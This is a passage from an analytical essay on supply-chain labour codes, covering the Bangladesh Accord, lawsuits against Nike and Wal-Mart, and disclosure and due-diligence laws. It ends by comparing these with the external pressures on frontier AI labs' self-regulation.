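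The memorandum signed by PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, and the German retailer Tchibo would take effect only once four major buyers had signed. Gap contributed to the text during 2011 but then refused to sign, and in October 2012 it announced its own programme. The scheme that Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros proposed after the Tazreen fire had no binding way to settle disputes and no commitments on prices or orders.

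The death toll at Rana Plaza only partly explains why brands signed the Accord. The Ali Enterprises fire in Karachi killed over 250 people in September 2012, yet brands did not extend a binding agreement to Pakistan until 2023. In Bangladesh, campaigners already had a finished text when Rana Plaza collapsed, and the unions gave brands until 15 May 2013 to accept a revised version.

For *After Rana Plaza*, Reinecke and Donaghey (2015) interviewed 29 people about the weeks after the collapse. Labels and documents in the rubble linked brands to the building, and the Worker Rights Consortium quickly gathered evidence of which brands had been buying from it. Some brands had tried to deny any connection. Primark could not deny its connection, and it was among the first to sign the Accord.

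Two global union federations led the negotiations: IndustriALL, which represents factory workers, and UNI, which represents shop workers. Unions in Bangladesh were too weak to threaten a strike, but UNI had members in H&M's shops. H&M was the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, and collective agreements covered 63 per cent of its employees worldwide. The Swedish shop workers' union took the matter to H&M's headquarters, while the Clean Clothes Campaign prepared a public campaign against the company. IndustriALL meanwhile pressed Inditex, the owner of Zara, and the two federations used the rivalry between the companies to put pressure on both. H&M announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost 40 companies followed within days.

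Of the 29 people interviewed, 16 worked for unions or campaign groups and only six for brands, so the account may overstate campaigners' influence. But one later case supports the account. Fruit of the Loom, which had already joined a rival scheme run by brands, signed the Accord in November 2013 after students campaigned at several American universities that licensed its clothes.

Each new signature also made the agreement more attractive to the next brand. Suppose a factory sells a tenth of its output to each of ten brands. If one of them threatens to leave, the owner risks a tenth of the factory's sales, but if eight threaten together, the owner risks 80 per cent. A brand that signs alongside its main competitors also has less reason to fear that they will undercut it by buying from unsafe factories. The signatories shared the cost of running the programme according to how much each bought:

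annual fee = programme cost × (brand's production in Bangladesh ÷ all signatories' production there)

Each brand's fee was proportional to its share of the signatories' production, up to a maximum of $500,000. If the programme cost $10 million a year, a brand with 3% of that production would pay $300,000.

The brands won some concessions. The campaign groups, which had been full parties to the earlier memorandum, became witnesses. Brands could choose how to support repairs, and if they dropped an unsafe factory, they no longer had to try to move its orders to another Bangladeshi factory. In return for that last change, they agreed to a programme of five years instead of two. The unions kept binding arbitration, which the industry's proposal had lacked.

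### The terms of the contract

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) put a steering committee in charge of the programme. Unions and companies each chose up to three members, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. If the committee could not agree, it decided by majority vote, so the companies could not block a proposal that the unions and the chair supported. Factory owners had a place on an advisory board but no vote on the committee.

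The committee appointed a safety inspector, who could not also work for a company, union or factory. The committee had no right to interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports except in cases of clear misconduct or incompetence. Specialist engineers inspected the factories for fire, electrical and structural safety. The social audit at Rana Plaza had not included structural checks.

As an example, suppose the engineers found that a six-storey factory had no protected staircase for escaping a fire. The contract set out what had to happen next:

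1. Within two weeks, the inspector sent a report to the factory's managers, its safety committee, any unions there and the brands.
2. Within six weeks, the inspector published the report with a repair plan. If the danger was severe and immediate, the inspector had to warn managers and worker representatives at once.
3. Every signatory that bought from the factory had to require the repairs by fixed dates.
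4. For its main suppliers, a brand also had to agree commercial terms that made the repairs financially feasible. It could pay higher prices, lend money, invest jointly or pay for the work itself.
5. If the factory had to close for the work, brands had to require the owner to keep paying the workers for up to six months.
6. If the owner refused to cooperate, each brand had to issue a notice and a warning, and then stop buying.

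If a brand failed in these duties, the unions could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could appeal to an arbitrator, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrator's ruling. Unlike Gap's scheme, the Bangladesh Accord could therefore penalise a brand as well as its suppliers, and the unions that could seek the penalty were not the brand's employees or contractors.

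The contract still left brands some discretion. They promised to maintain their orders with major suppliers for two years, but only if this was "commercially viable". The contract defined neither that term nor "financially feasible". The full programme, including training, had to cover factories making at least 30 per cent of each brand's Bangladeshi production. Up to 35 per cent could come from small or occasional suppliers, which received only a limited inspection unless it revealed a high risk. The public could learn that a building was dangerous, but the published list of factories did not show which brands bought from each one.

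### Two brands taken to arbitration

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two global fashion brands. According to IndustriALL, the dispute was over whether the brands had made their suppliers finish repairs by the deadlines and had agreed terms that let the suppliers afford the work.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) describes the two cases, which the unions filed in July and October 2016. The court, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered both, and a panel of three arbitrators was in place by February 2017. In September 2017 the panel ruled that it could hear the claims. It also allowed basic facts about the cases to be made public, but not the brands' names. It planned a hearing for March 2018, but one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. Both had met the settlement terms by June, and the panel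 closed the cases on 17 July 2018.

One brand agreed to pay 2.3 million dollars. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* called this one of the largest payments by a brand to fix dangers in its supply chain. The money went towards repairs, and The Independent (Bangladesh)'s *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018) reported that the programme would distribute it among all eligible factories.

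These settlements are the clearest evidence that unions could use the contract to make a brand pay. But the process was slow, taking two years from the first filing, and workers could still have been using the disputed buildings during that time. Because both brands settled, the arbitrators never decided what made a repair financially feasible, so later claimants had no ruling to rely on. Secrecy also protected the two brands from the bad publicity that had persuaded many companies to sign.

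### Hazards found and repaired

The engineers finished their first round of inspections in September 2014, well within the two years the contract allowed. They visited 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. The programme later grew to 1,600 factories with over two million workers, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*.

Repairs took much longer, and many factories still had work to do when the five-year term ended in 2018. The brands and unions signed a second agreement to continue the programme. Wikipedia's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* reports that 90 per cent of the original hazards had been repaired by September 2019. In April 2026, IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* gave a figure of 81 per cent, after more than 48,000 inspections. The later figure includes hazards from new factories and newer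 types of inspection, such as boiler checks, so the drop does not mean that buildings had become more dangerous.

Such a percentage counts every hazard equally, although a missing fire door and a badly labelled switch are very different dangers. A factory can finish most of its list while leaving the most expensive and important items, such as strengthening columns, until last. Delays have also continued. The International Accord's *Recap* reports that, at a 2025 meeting of signatories, staff presented measures to speed up repairs in Bangladesh, including earlier meetings with factories that fell behind.

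There is no good estimate of how many lives the repairs saved. Disasters on the scale of Rana Plaza are so rare that their absence proves little by itself. The engineering evidence is more useful, because a factory with working alarms and unlocked exits is safer even if it never has a fire. Counting repairs also avoids one weakness of social audits, which is that owners can coach workers on what to tell inspectors.

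### The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety

Walmart and Gap belonged to the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, not the Bangladesh Accord. Boudreau studied the Alliance's safety committees. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected buildings, trained workers and suspended factories that failed to make repairs, but the brands ran it. Unions did not have an equal vote and could not take a member to arbitration for failing to support its suppliers.

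The Alliance reported that 93 per cent of repairs at its factories were complete when it closed at the end of 2018. We can't tell from this figure whether the brand-run programme worked better than the Accord, because each programme counted its own repairs and covered different factories. A programme can also raise its average by suspending the factories that are furthest behind. Many factories supplied members of both programmes, so both could count the same new fire door. Nobody assigned brands or factories to the two programmes at random, and a brand that accepted union enforcement may have differed in other ways from one that refused it.

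The Alliance's record suggests that brands can get many buildings repaired without giving unions the power to enforce the contract, at least when they act together and under international scrutiny. Boudreau's trial also found modest gains in Alliance factories. But Bangladesh Accord inspectors were working in the same industry at the same time, so journalists and campaigners could compare the Alliance with a rival. We cannot tell whether its members would have done as much if no binding agreement had existed.

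The unions recovered money from an Accord signatory that they accused of breaking its promises. A supplier or worker with the same complaint about an Alliance member had to rely on that member's goodwill or on the other brands.

### Working conditions and pay after Rana Plaza

*The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) found that working conditions in the garment industry improved after the reforms that followed Rana Plaza. But women's wages, after an initial rise, fell in the longer run, and workers became less likely to have a formal contract.

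The study used six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour force survey, which is based on interviews with workers and so does not depend on auditors or factory records. Like Makioka's study of Indonesia, it used a synthetic control, but one built from other industries instead of other firms.

The results reflect everything that changed in the industry after the collapse, including, as Bossavie and colleagues note, a higher minimum wage, safety inspections and buyers' greater reluctance to let suppliers subcontract to small factories. We therefore cannot tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the Bangladesh Accord, or whether the agreement contributed to the fall in wages. Wages probably fell partly because the government raised the minimum wage in 2013 and then left it unchanged for five years while prices rose. Some owners may also have held down pay to cover the cost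 of repairs.

The Bangladesh Accord had no clause on wage levels, and pay remains a source of conflict. In autumn 2026 garment workers demanded a monthly minimum of 30,000 taka, up from 12,500. The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment-makers threaten to quit wage talks* (2026) reported that 147 factories were closed on 14 November because of the unrest. A government-appointed board then raised the minimum by 36 per cent to 17,000 taka, about 136 dollars (Singsit, 2026, *Bangladesh hikes garment minimum wage by 36%, falling short of demands*).

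The Accord also did less for union rights than for safety. Workers won the right to refuse dangerous work, a right that might have saved those who went back into Rana Plaza after an initial evacuation. Workers also had to hold at least half the seats on factory safety committees. But brands did not have to make suppliers bargain with a union over pay. Around the time the agreement began, only 222 unions were registered in an industry of more than 4,000 factories.

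### The dispute over who should control inspections

Factory owners had reason to resent the arrangement. Brands and unions wrote the rules, and the owners had to follow them and pay for the work unless a brand offered money. Ashwin et al. (2020) describe a disagreement among scholars. Some stress that the agreement gave workers more of a voice, while others argue that it combined the brands' power against their suppliers and left the industry's profits as unequally shared as before. Both can be true, since the same threat protected workers from unsafe buildings and let brands impose costs on the owners.

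Factory owners challenged the programme in the Bangladeshi courts, and the government wanted national control over inspections. In May 2019 the programme's steering committee agreed with the main manufacturers' association to hand the work to a new body in Bangladesh, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. Manufacturers, brands and unions each have a third of the seats on its board. This gave owners a say in rules that bind them, but it also let them vote on how their own factories are inspected. The unions' share fell from half of the elected seats to a third.

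Brands and unions kept a binding contract alongside the new council. The International Accord replaced the earlier agreements in September 2021 and began with 77 brands. According to the International Accord, it had 300 brands by September 2026, more than any earlier agreement, and together they bought from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

The Accord's inspections do not reach every workplace. In October 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in the Mirpur area of Dhaka killed at least 16 people. The International Accord knew of no signatory that had listed the premises as a supplier when it published *Condolences for the Mirpur Factory Fire Victims* (2025). A private contract can protect workers only in places that its signatories acknowledge using. Government inspectors can enter any factory, and in July 2026 they stopped production at three garment factories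 over building safety (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*).

### Extending the agreement to Pakistan

Early inspections in Pakistan found familiar dangers. None of the seven factories in a pilot had adequate fire exits, according to The News International's *129 global brands and retailers have joined Pakistan Accord*. Inspectors had visited more than 245 factories in 2025 and 351 by March 2026. The Pakistan Accord also tries to settle the cost of repairs earlier. By August 2026 it had prepared more than 80 preliminary finance schedules so that each owner and the brands could negotiate from the same estimate. On 2 December 2026, International Accord's *Pakistan Accord Supplier Advisory Board Reaffirms Strong Support for Workplace Safety* announced that a suppliers' body backed the programme, support that the Bangladesh programme had struggled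 to win.

The expansion suggests that brands will sometimes accept binding rules without a new disaster, although many of them already knew the contract they were extending. Keeping a signatory is also easier than recruiting one. The International Accord's current term ends on 31 December 2026 and renews automatically for another three years. IndustriALL wants to use the renewal negotiations to widen the Accord's coverage and complaints system, but fears that brands will try to weaken the terms.

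Brands can still refuse to take part. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) reported that more than 100 brands re-signed when the Pakistan Accord was renewed from January 2026, but that four that buy from Pakistani factories, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, said they would not. The unions can criticise those four companies but cannot take them to arbitration under the agreement, because the companies have not signed it.

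## How did courts and legislatures turn codes into legal duties?

Without a contract like the Bangladesh Accord, anyone who wants to hold a company to its code has to rely on general law, and until the 2010s few laws dealt with supply chains. Two California lawsuits tested the older law. In one, an activist accused Nike of lying about its factories. In the other, workers at Wal-Mart's suppliers tried to enforce the company's code as a contract.

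### Nike's defence of its factories

When journalists and campaigners attacked conditions at its Asian suppliers in 1996 and 1997, Nike replied with press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. The company claimed that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage and were protected from physical and sexual abuse, and that factories followed local safety laws. Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued in April 1998 under California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising, which at the time let anyone sue on behalf of the public. He wanted Nike to give up money it had earned through the statements and to run a campaign correcting them.

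Whether Nike could be liable at all depended on the constitutional right to free speech. American courts strongly protect speech on public questions and tolerate some errors of fact, because fear of lawsuits could also silence people who are telling the truth. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection, and a state may ban it entirely if it is false or misleading. Two lower courts treated Nike's statements as part of a public debate and dismissed the case. The California Supreme Court's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002) reversed them by four votes to three. The majority looked at three things:

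- **The speaker.** Nike was engaged in commerce, since it sold shoes and clothes.
- **The audience.** University athletic departments buy a lot of shoes, and Nike's director of communications had written to a newspaper about what shoppers should remember "during the shopping season".
- **The content.** Nike had made factual claims about its own business in order to protect its sales.

The majority gave full protection to Nike's opinions on globalisation and on how much responsibility American companies should take for foreign factories, but not to its claims about wages and safety. They reasoned that a company can easily check facts about its own operations, and that it will keep advertising even if it has to be careful. The first point is weaker for supply chains than for most advertising, because a brand whose auditors were shown a false payroll may sincerely believe that its suppliers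 pay the legal wage. Justice Chin, dissenting, objected that critics had full protection when they accused Nike of running sweatshops, while Nike risked a lawsuit over any factual mistake in its reply.

Nike appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard the case in April 2003. Two months later, the Court dismissed the appeal in a single sentence, in *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Kasky* (2003). Justice Stevens, joined by two colleagues, explained that the California court had not yet made a final decision for them to review, according to UPI's *Commerical free speech case dismissed* (2003).

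The parties settled that September. Nike (2003) admitted no liability but agreed to spend 1.5 million dollars on monitoring and worker programmes through the Fair Labor Association, to which it already belonged. No court ruled on whether its statements were true. The US Supreme Court never decided whether the Constitution allows such suits, so the ruling binds only California's courts. Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* lists a California appeal court among those that cited the ruling in 2025. But in 2004 the state's voters made it harder to bring a similar case by requiring private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves.

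### Why Wal-Mart's workers had no contract to enforce

Employees of Wal-Mart suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued the company in 2005. They mainly argued that Wal-Mart's supplier code gave them rights under contract law even though they had not signed anything. The law sometimes allows this. For example, if a man buys life insurance and names his wife as the beneficiary, she can claim the money even though only he and the insurer made the contract.

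Wal-Mart's supply contracts included its code and a statement that the company "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection" to monitor suppliers. The suppliers' workers argued that this was a promise to inspect, made for their benefit. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2009, in a ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*. The judges concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without accepting a duty to do so. They noted that the statement came under the heading "Right of Inspection". A supplier that broke the code could lose its orders, but the contract set no penalty for Wal-Mart if it never sent an inspector.

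The suppliers had clearly promised Wal-Mart that they would follow the code. Workers might be able to enforce that promise against the suppliers, who employed them, but not against Wal-Mart, which had received it.

The workers' other arguments also failed. Wal-Mart set prices, deadlines and quality standards, but it did not direct the workers' daily tasks, so it was not their employer. Because it had no duty to protect them, it could not be liable for careless inspections. The judges reached these conclusions even though, at this stage, they had to assume that the workers' allegations were true, including that only 8 per cent of audits in 2004 were unannounced and that inspectors faced pressure to write favourable reports.

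The decision depended heavily on the wording of Wal-Mart's contracts. A buyer that had agreed to inspect each factory twice a year, and to compensate workers if it didn't, might have lost. The Bangladesh Accord later avoided the problem by making unions parties to the contract.

### Promising less, or promising vaguely

Suppose a brand tells Californian shoppers that its suppliers pay at least the minimum wage, and agrees in its supply contracts to inspect every factory once a year. The Nike ruling exposes the brand to a false advertising claim if a supplier underpays, and under the reasoning in the Wal-Mart case, a binding duty to inspect could help workers sue. A cautious lawyer would advise the brand to write that it "expects" suppliers to pay the minimum wage and "may" inspect them. Customers would hardly notice the difference, but both promises would be almost impossible to break. The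 brand could reduce its legal risk further by publishing nothing.

Nike did withdraw for a time, deciding not to release its 2002 corporate responsibility report and to limit its public appearances in California (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case*, 2003). However, Nike had an interest in showing that the ruling did harm. It began reporting again in 2005 and included a list of its suppliers' factories. Codes also kept spreading after both cases, so the rulings probably influenced how companies worded their promises more than whether they made them.

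### Laws that require disclosure

A legislature can limit this retreat by requiring companies to disclose information. California passed the first such supply chain law in 2010. Retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts above $100 million must state online what they do about slavery and human trafficking among their suppliers, including whether they audit those suppliers. The British Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement approved by the board.

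Neither law requires a company to investigate its supply chain or to act on what it finds. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. If it publishes nothing, California's attorney general or the British government can ask a court to order a statement, but neither law provides for a fine simply for failing to publish.

In 2019, an independent review commissioned by the British government estimated that about 40 per cent of the companies covered by the law were not complying at all. Ministers obtained no court orders to enforce it in its first five years. The companies that did comply published statements that campaigners could usefully compare, but a list of policies and audits is weak evidence of whether anyone is being forced to work.

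California's weak disclosure law even helped one company avoid a stronger requirement. In 2015 consumers sued Nestlé for failing to disclose on its cat food packaging that some of the fish probably came from forced labour in Thailand. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the legislature had already decided what companies must disclose about forced labour and that Nestlé did not have to add anything to the label.

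### Laws that require companies to look for abuses

Due diligence laws go further by requiring companies to find, prevent and remedy abuses in their supply chains. The table lists the main supply chain laws, from the least demanding to the one that can stop goods at the border. The EU entry reflects the directive as amended in 2026.

| Law | Main duty | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
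| California, 2010 | State what the company does about slavery | State attorney general | Court order to publish |
| Britain, 2015 | Publish an annual statement on slavery | Government, through the courts | Court order to publish |
| France, 2017 | Publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses | Unions, campaign groups and victims, through the courts | Court orders, daily payments for delay, damages |
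| Germany, 2021 | Analyse risks, act on them and run a complaints procedure | A federal agency | Fines of up to 2 per cent of turnover for the largest companies; exclusion from public contracts |
| EU, 2024 | Find, prevent and remedy abuses | National authorities | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover; damages where national law allows |
| United States, 2021 | Show that goods linked to Xinjiang did not involve forced labour | Customs officers | Refusal or seizure of the goods |

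The French law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide. Unions and campaign groups can give a company formal notice that its plan is inadequate and go to court after three months. In the first ruling on the content of a plan, in December 2023, a Paris court found that the postal company La Poste had described its risks too generally. It ordered La Poste to identify them precisely, assess its subcontractors on that basis and consult unions on its complaints system. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. But the judges would not dictate which protections La Poste should adopt. The case is good evidence that a union can force a company to write a better plan, but it doesn't show that workers were safer afterwards.

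Germany's law took effect in 2023 for companies with at least 3,000 employees in the country, and a year later for those with at least 1,000. A regulator enforces it, and it gives victims no new right to claim damages. Companies must examine their own operations and direct suppliers, but need to look further down the chain only when they have specific evidence of a problem. A brand could therefore meet the basic duty without examining the subcontractors that social auditors also seldom visit. The law is too recent for a reliable measure of its effect on factories.

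The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in June 2024, required all member states to pass a law of this kind. Vandenbroucke explains that the companies it covered must adopt a code of conduct, obtain contractual assurances from their business partners that they will follow it, and verify that they do. This addresses symbolic adoption, since a company can no longer publish a code and never mention it to its suppliers. However, the directive leaves companies to write most of the code's content.

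Some of these laws also cover AI companies as buyers. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, reviewed more than a dozen enacted and proposed laws with cases in mind such as the low-paid Kenyan workers who processed violent text for OpenAI. Johnston found important gaps, partly because many of the laws focus on physical goods rather than services such as data labelling. These laws deal with how companies treat the people who help build AI models, and other statutes cover the models' safety.

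### The American ban on goods from Xinjiang

The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but for decades customs officers rarely used the power. Until 2016 they also had to let in goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 shifted the burden of proof to importers. Since June 2022, customs officers must presume that anything made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, involved forced labour. An importer can rebut this only with clear and convincing evidence.

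Under a disclosure law, a brand selling a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Xinjiang cotton could report that it audits the Vietnamese factory. Under a due diligence law, it would have to consider whether the cotton was a serious risk. Under the import ban, it loses the shipment unless it can show that the cotton came from elsewhere or prove that nobody was forced to produce it. In Becker's terms, the presumption makes the penalty much more likely, because officials no longer have to find the abuse themselves.

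By mid-2025 customs officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments under the act, worth over three billion dollars, and refused entry to most of them. This is far more enforcement than any of the other laws has produced. The stopped shipments are weaker evidence that forced labour declined, because producers in Xinjiang can sell to other countries, and importers can send cleaner goods to America and the rest elsewhere. The EU adopted its own ban in 2024, due to apply from December 2027, but European authorities will have to prove that forced labour took place.

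### How the EU and Germany weakened their laws

The European Commission proposed to scale back the EU directive before member states had to apply it. The changes were part of a package called Omnibus I, which governments finally approved on 24 February 2026, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). It came into force on 18 March. The table compares the two versions, using the official text on EUR-Lex for the new rules.

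| | Directive of 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and 450 million euros in worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros |
| Maximum fine | At least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover | 3 per cent |
| Liability to victims | A common EU rule | Left to national law |
| Last resort with an abusive supplier | End the relationship | Suspend it |
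| Climate transition plan | Required | Removed |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From 26 July 2029 |

Member states now have until 26 July 2028 to pass their laws, and companies must publish annual statements for financial years starting from 2030. A foreign company is covered if its turnover within the EU exceeds 1.5 billion euros.

The change to liability may matter most to workers. EAPIL's *EP’s First Reading on the Proposal to Amend the Corporate Sustainability Due* (2025) describes the deleted rule, which made a company liable for damage if it intentionally or negligently failed in its duties to prevent or end abuses, unless its business partners alone had caused the harm. Countries no longer have to make companies liable for such failures or ensure that their own liability rules apply when the harm happens abroad. They must still ensure full compensation when a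 company is liable under national law.

A case over the Ali Enterprises fire shows why the last change matters. A survivor and three relatives of workers who died sued the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, in a Dortmund court. The court applied Pakistani law because EU rules on cross-border claims normally require the law of the country where the damage occurred. In 2019 it dismissed the case because the time limit under that law had passed, without deciding whether KiK was at fault.

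In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, Rühl (2026) argues that countries should introduce civil liability anyway and make sure that victims can pursue claims in European courts. The revised directive leaves them free to do so. But it stops them from setting general due diligence duties stricter than its own on most of the core steps, such as identifying and addressing abuses. They can still pass stricter rules for specific products or risks. A country that wanted a stronger general law might therefore have had more freedom to pass one without the directive.

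The EU said it made the changes to reduce costs and make European companies more competitive. *By Invitation Only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, found that policymakers relied on a small number of closed meetings in which large companies and those with American links were over-represented. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, also found maladministration. Meeting records can show who had access to policymakers but not whose arguments persuaded them, and some politicians already wanted less regulation. Even so, companies that had failed to stop a binding law had a second chance to weaken it before it applied to them.

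Germany began to loosen its own supply chain law at about the same time. In September 2025 its cabinet approved a bill to abolish the annual reports that companies had to file and to limit fines to serious violations. The bill would keep the duties to analyse and address risks. That autumn, ministers also told the federal agency to stop reviewing the reports, so enforcement weakened before parliament had changed the law.

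### When an audit counts as diligence

Due diligence laws mostly require companies to make a reasonable effort, because no brand can guarantee conditions in every factory. Regulators then have to decide what effort is enough, and companies already have social audits to offer as evidence. The EU directive allows companies to use "independent third-party verification" to check that suppliers follow a code. Vandenbroucke reports that scholars worry authorities will accept an ordinary social audit as adequate. The 2026 changes also allow companies to get information from industry and multi-stakeholder initiatives, the kind of bodies that MSI Integrity judged unfit to hold companies to account.

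The new procedure could make bad audits more influential. A company first surveys where abuses are most likely and most severe, using only information reasonably available to it, and then investigates in depth only the areas the survey identifies. Suppose managers at a group of Indian factories keep false time cards, so a brand's audits report 58-hour weeks when the real ones are longer. The brand could reasonably class excessive overtime there as a low risk and look elsewhere. If it has followed the procedure properly, it faces no penalty under the directive for the abuses it missed. If a journalist exposed the overtime and asked why the brand had not looked, the brand could now reply that it had done what the EU required.

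The directive does not make an audit conclusive proof, and a regulator could demand unannounced visits, confidential interviews away from the factory, or repeat inspections like those in Gujarat. In 2021, American officials warned companies that audits alone might not be credible in Xinjiang because auditors faced harassment and workers could not speak freely. Several auditing firms had already stopped working in the region.

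### Companies that asked for binding rules

Some brands wanted these laws. In December 2019, 42 companies publicly called for a German supply chain law. They included Tchibo, one of the two companies that had signed the early safety memorandum in Bangladesh, and KiK, which had just been the defendant in the Dortmund case. In January 2025, Unilever, Mars and Nestlé were among the companies that urged the European Commission not to reopen the due diligence directive.

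Their reasons may have been self-interested. If a brand buys 50 million shirts a year and pays 40 cents more per shirt to suppliers with better conditions, it spends an extra 20 million dollars a year. A less careful rival avoids that expense and can charge lower prices. A law that makes both companies pay removes the disadvantage and costs the first brand little, since it already pays. A single EU law would also be simpler to follow than a different one in each country, and companies that had spent money preparing for the directive stood to lose some of it if the rules changed. A brand may also prefer a moderate law now to a harsher one after the next disaster.

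Companies that publicly supported a law did not always support its strongest provisions. They could favour a general duty of care but oppose civil liability, and leave the opposition to their trade associations. Germany's main employers' and industry federations campaigned against the supply chain law that some of the country's best-known brands had asked for.

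## How far does the comparison with AI labs hold?

Gap got some of its suppliers to improve by threatening to buy elsewhere. No company has that leverage over a frontier lab, which enforces its own commitments.

### How a lab polices itself

Inside a lab, the people who check a model may depend on the people who want to release it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and that the board relied on this group to learn about dangerous capabilities. Caputo proposed that the board should ratify the appointments, protect members from dismissal and give them a budget independent of the company's growth.

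Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, mostly leaves final decisions about risk to management. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses. Gap's managers could move an order to another factory when they dropped one, but a chief executive who blocks a release gives up the company's own revenue and perhaps its lead.

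Brands sometimes make promises about their own buying practices, and these are probably more like a lab's promises than the labour codes are. Suppose a brand promises its suppliers 60 days' notice of every order. In a busy season its buyers give 30 days, and a factory meets the date by making people work at night. The factory owner knows the brand broke its promise but says nothing, because the factory needs the next order, and the auditor records the overtime as the factory's violation. Similarly, if a lab promises eight weeks of testing and allows three, most of the people who know about it depend on the lab for their jobs.

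Researchers have studied these promises much less than codes, and their few findings are discouraging. Suppliers in several industries blamed their overtime on buyers' deadlines, and few initiatives required brands to buy responsibly. The main exception is the Bangladesh Accord, under which unions took two brands to arbitration over whether they had made repairs affordable. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, also consisted of companies' promises about their own plants, and its members cleaned up no faster than non-members. Gap's results are therefore probably too optimistic a guide to what a lab will do when nobody outside can punish it.

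### Who could threaten a lab?

Large customers come closest to Gap's position. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was 16.28 billion dollars in the first half of 2026. About 80 per cent came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let customers leave with little or no notice. But Gap was often a factory's main customer, whereas a bank that left Anthropic would take only its own spending unless others followed. Anthropic has also tried to move businesses onto multi-year contracts they cannot cancel by offering lower prices.

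Customers also care about some harms more than others. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic’s IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, argues that Anthropic sells trust and predictability to clients such as banks, insurers and drugmakers. A bank has good reason to leave if a model leaks its data, but much less if the model might help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the bank would bear only a tiny share of the damage. Gadinis thinks a less constrained chatbot attracts more use at xAI, which relies heavily on advertising, so its customers may reward it for having fewer safeguards.

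Cloud providers could switch off the computers that run a lab's models. However, Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, most of it with Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, and a provider that cut it off would lose a very large customer. Alphabet and SpaceXAI also sell competing models, so if either cut Anthropic off, a competition authority might ask whether safety was the real motive. The contracts also make it more expensive for Anthropic to delay a release, because it owes much of the money even if its customers use little AI.

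Unlike a social auditor, an insurer may have to pay for a danger it overlooks. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) doubts that this incentive would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. In the American nuclear industry, private insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government insures losses above that. Cyber insurers did eventually persuade clients to take basic precautions, such as multi-factor authentication. Insurers might therefore stop the worst practices at AI labs, but they are less likely to identify the best ones.

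Investors have little formal power at Anthropic. According to the *S-1*, the prospectus it filed in October, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The trust can elect a majority of the board, and business partners mostly hold shares without votes. Sharma adds that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held 10 per cent of the relevant votes for at least a year. This protects directors from investors who want a faster release, but it also gives investors who want a slower one little leverage.

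A stock exchange could make safety a condition of listing. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that one small American exchange has proposed annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reports. But companies choose where to list, and Anthropic's prospectus refers to Nasdaq's rules.

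Governments buy AI as well. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests making compliance with safety standards a condition of federal contracts. But a government customer may want fewer limits. Anthropic clashed with the federal government to keep its own ban on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company listed the Pentagon among its risks for investors.

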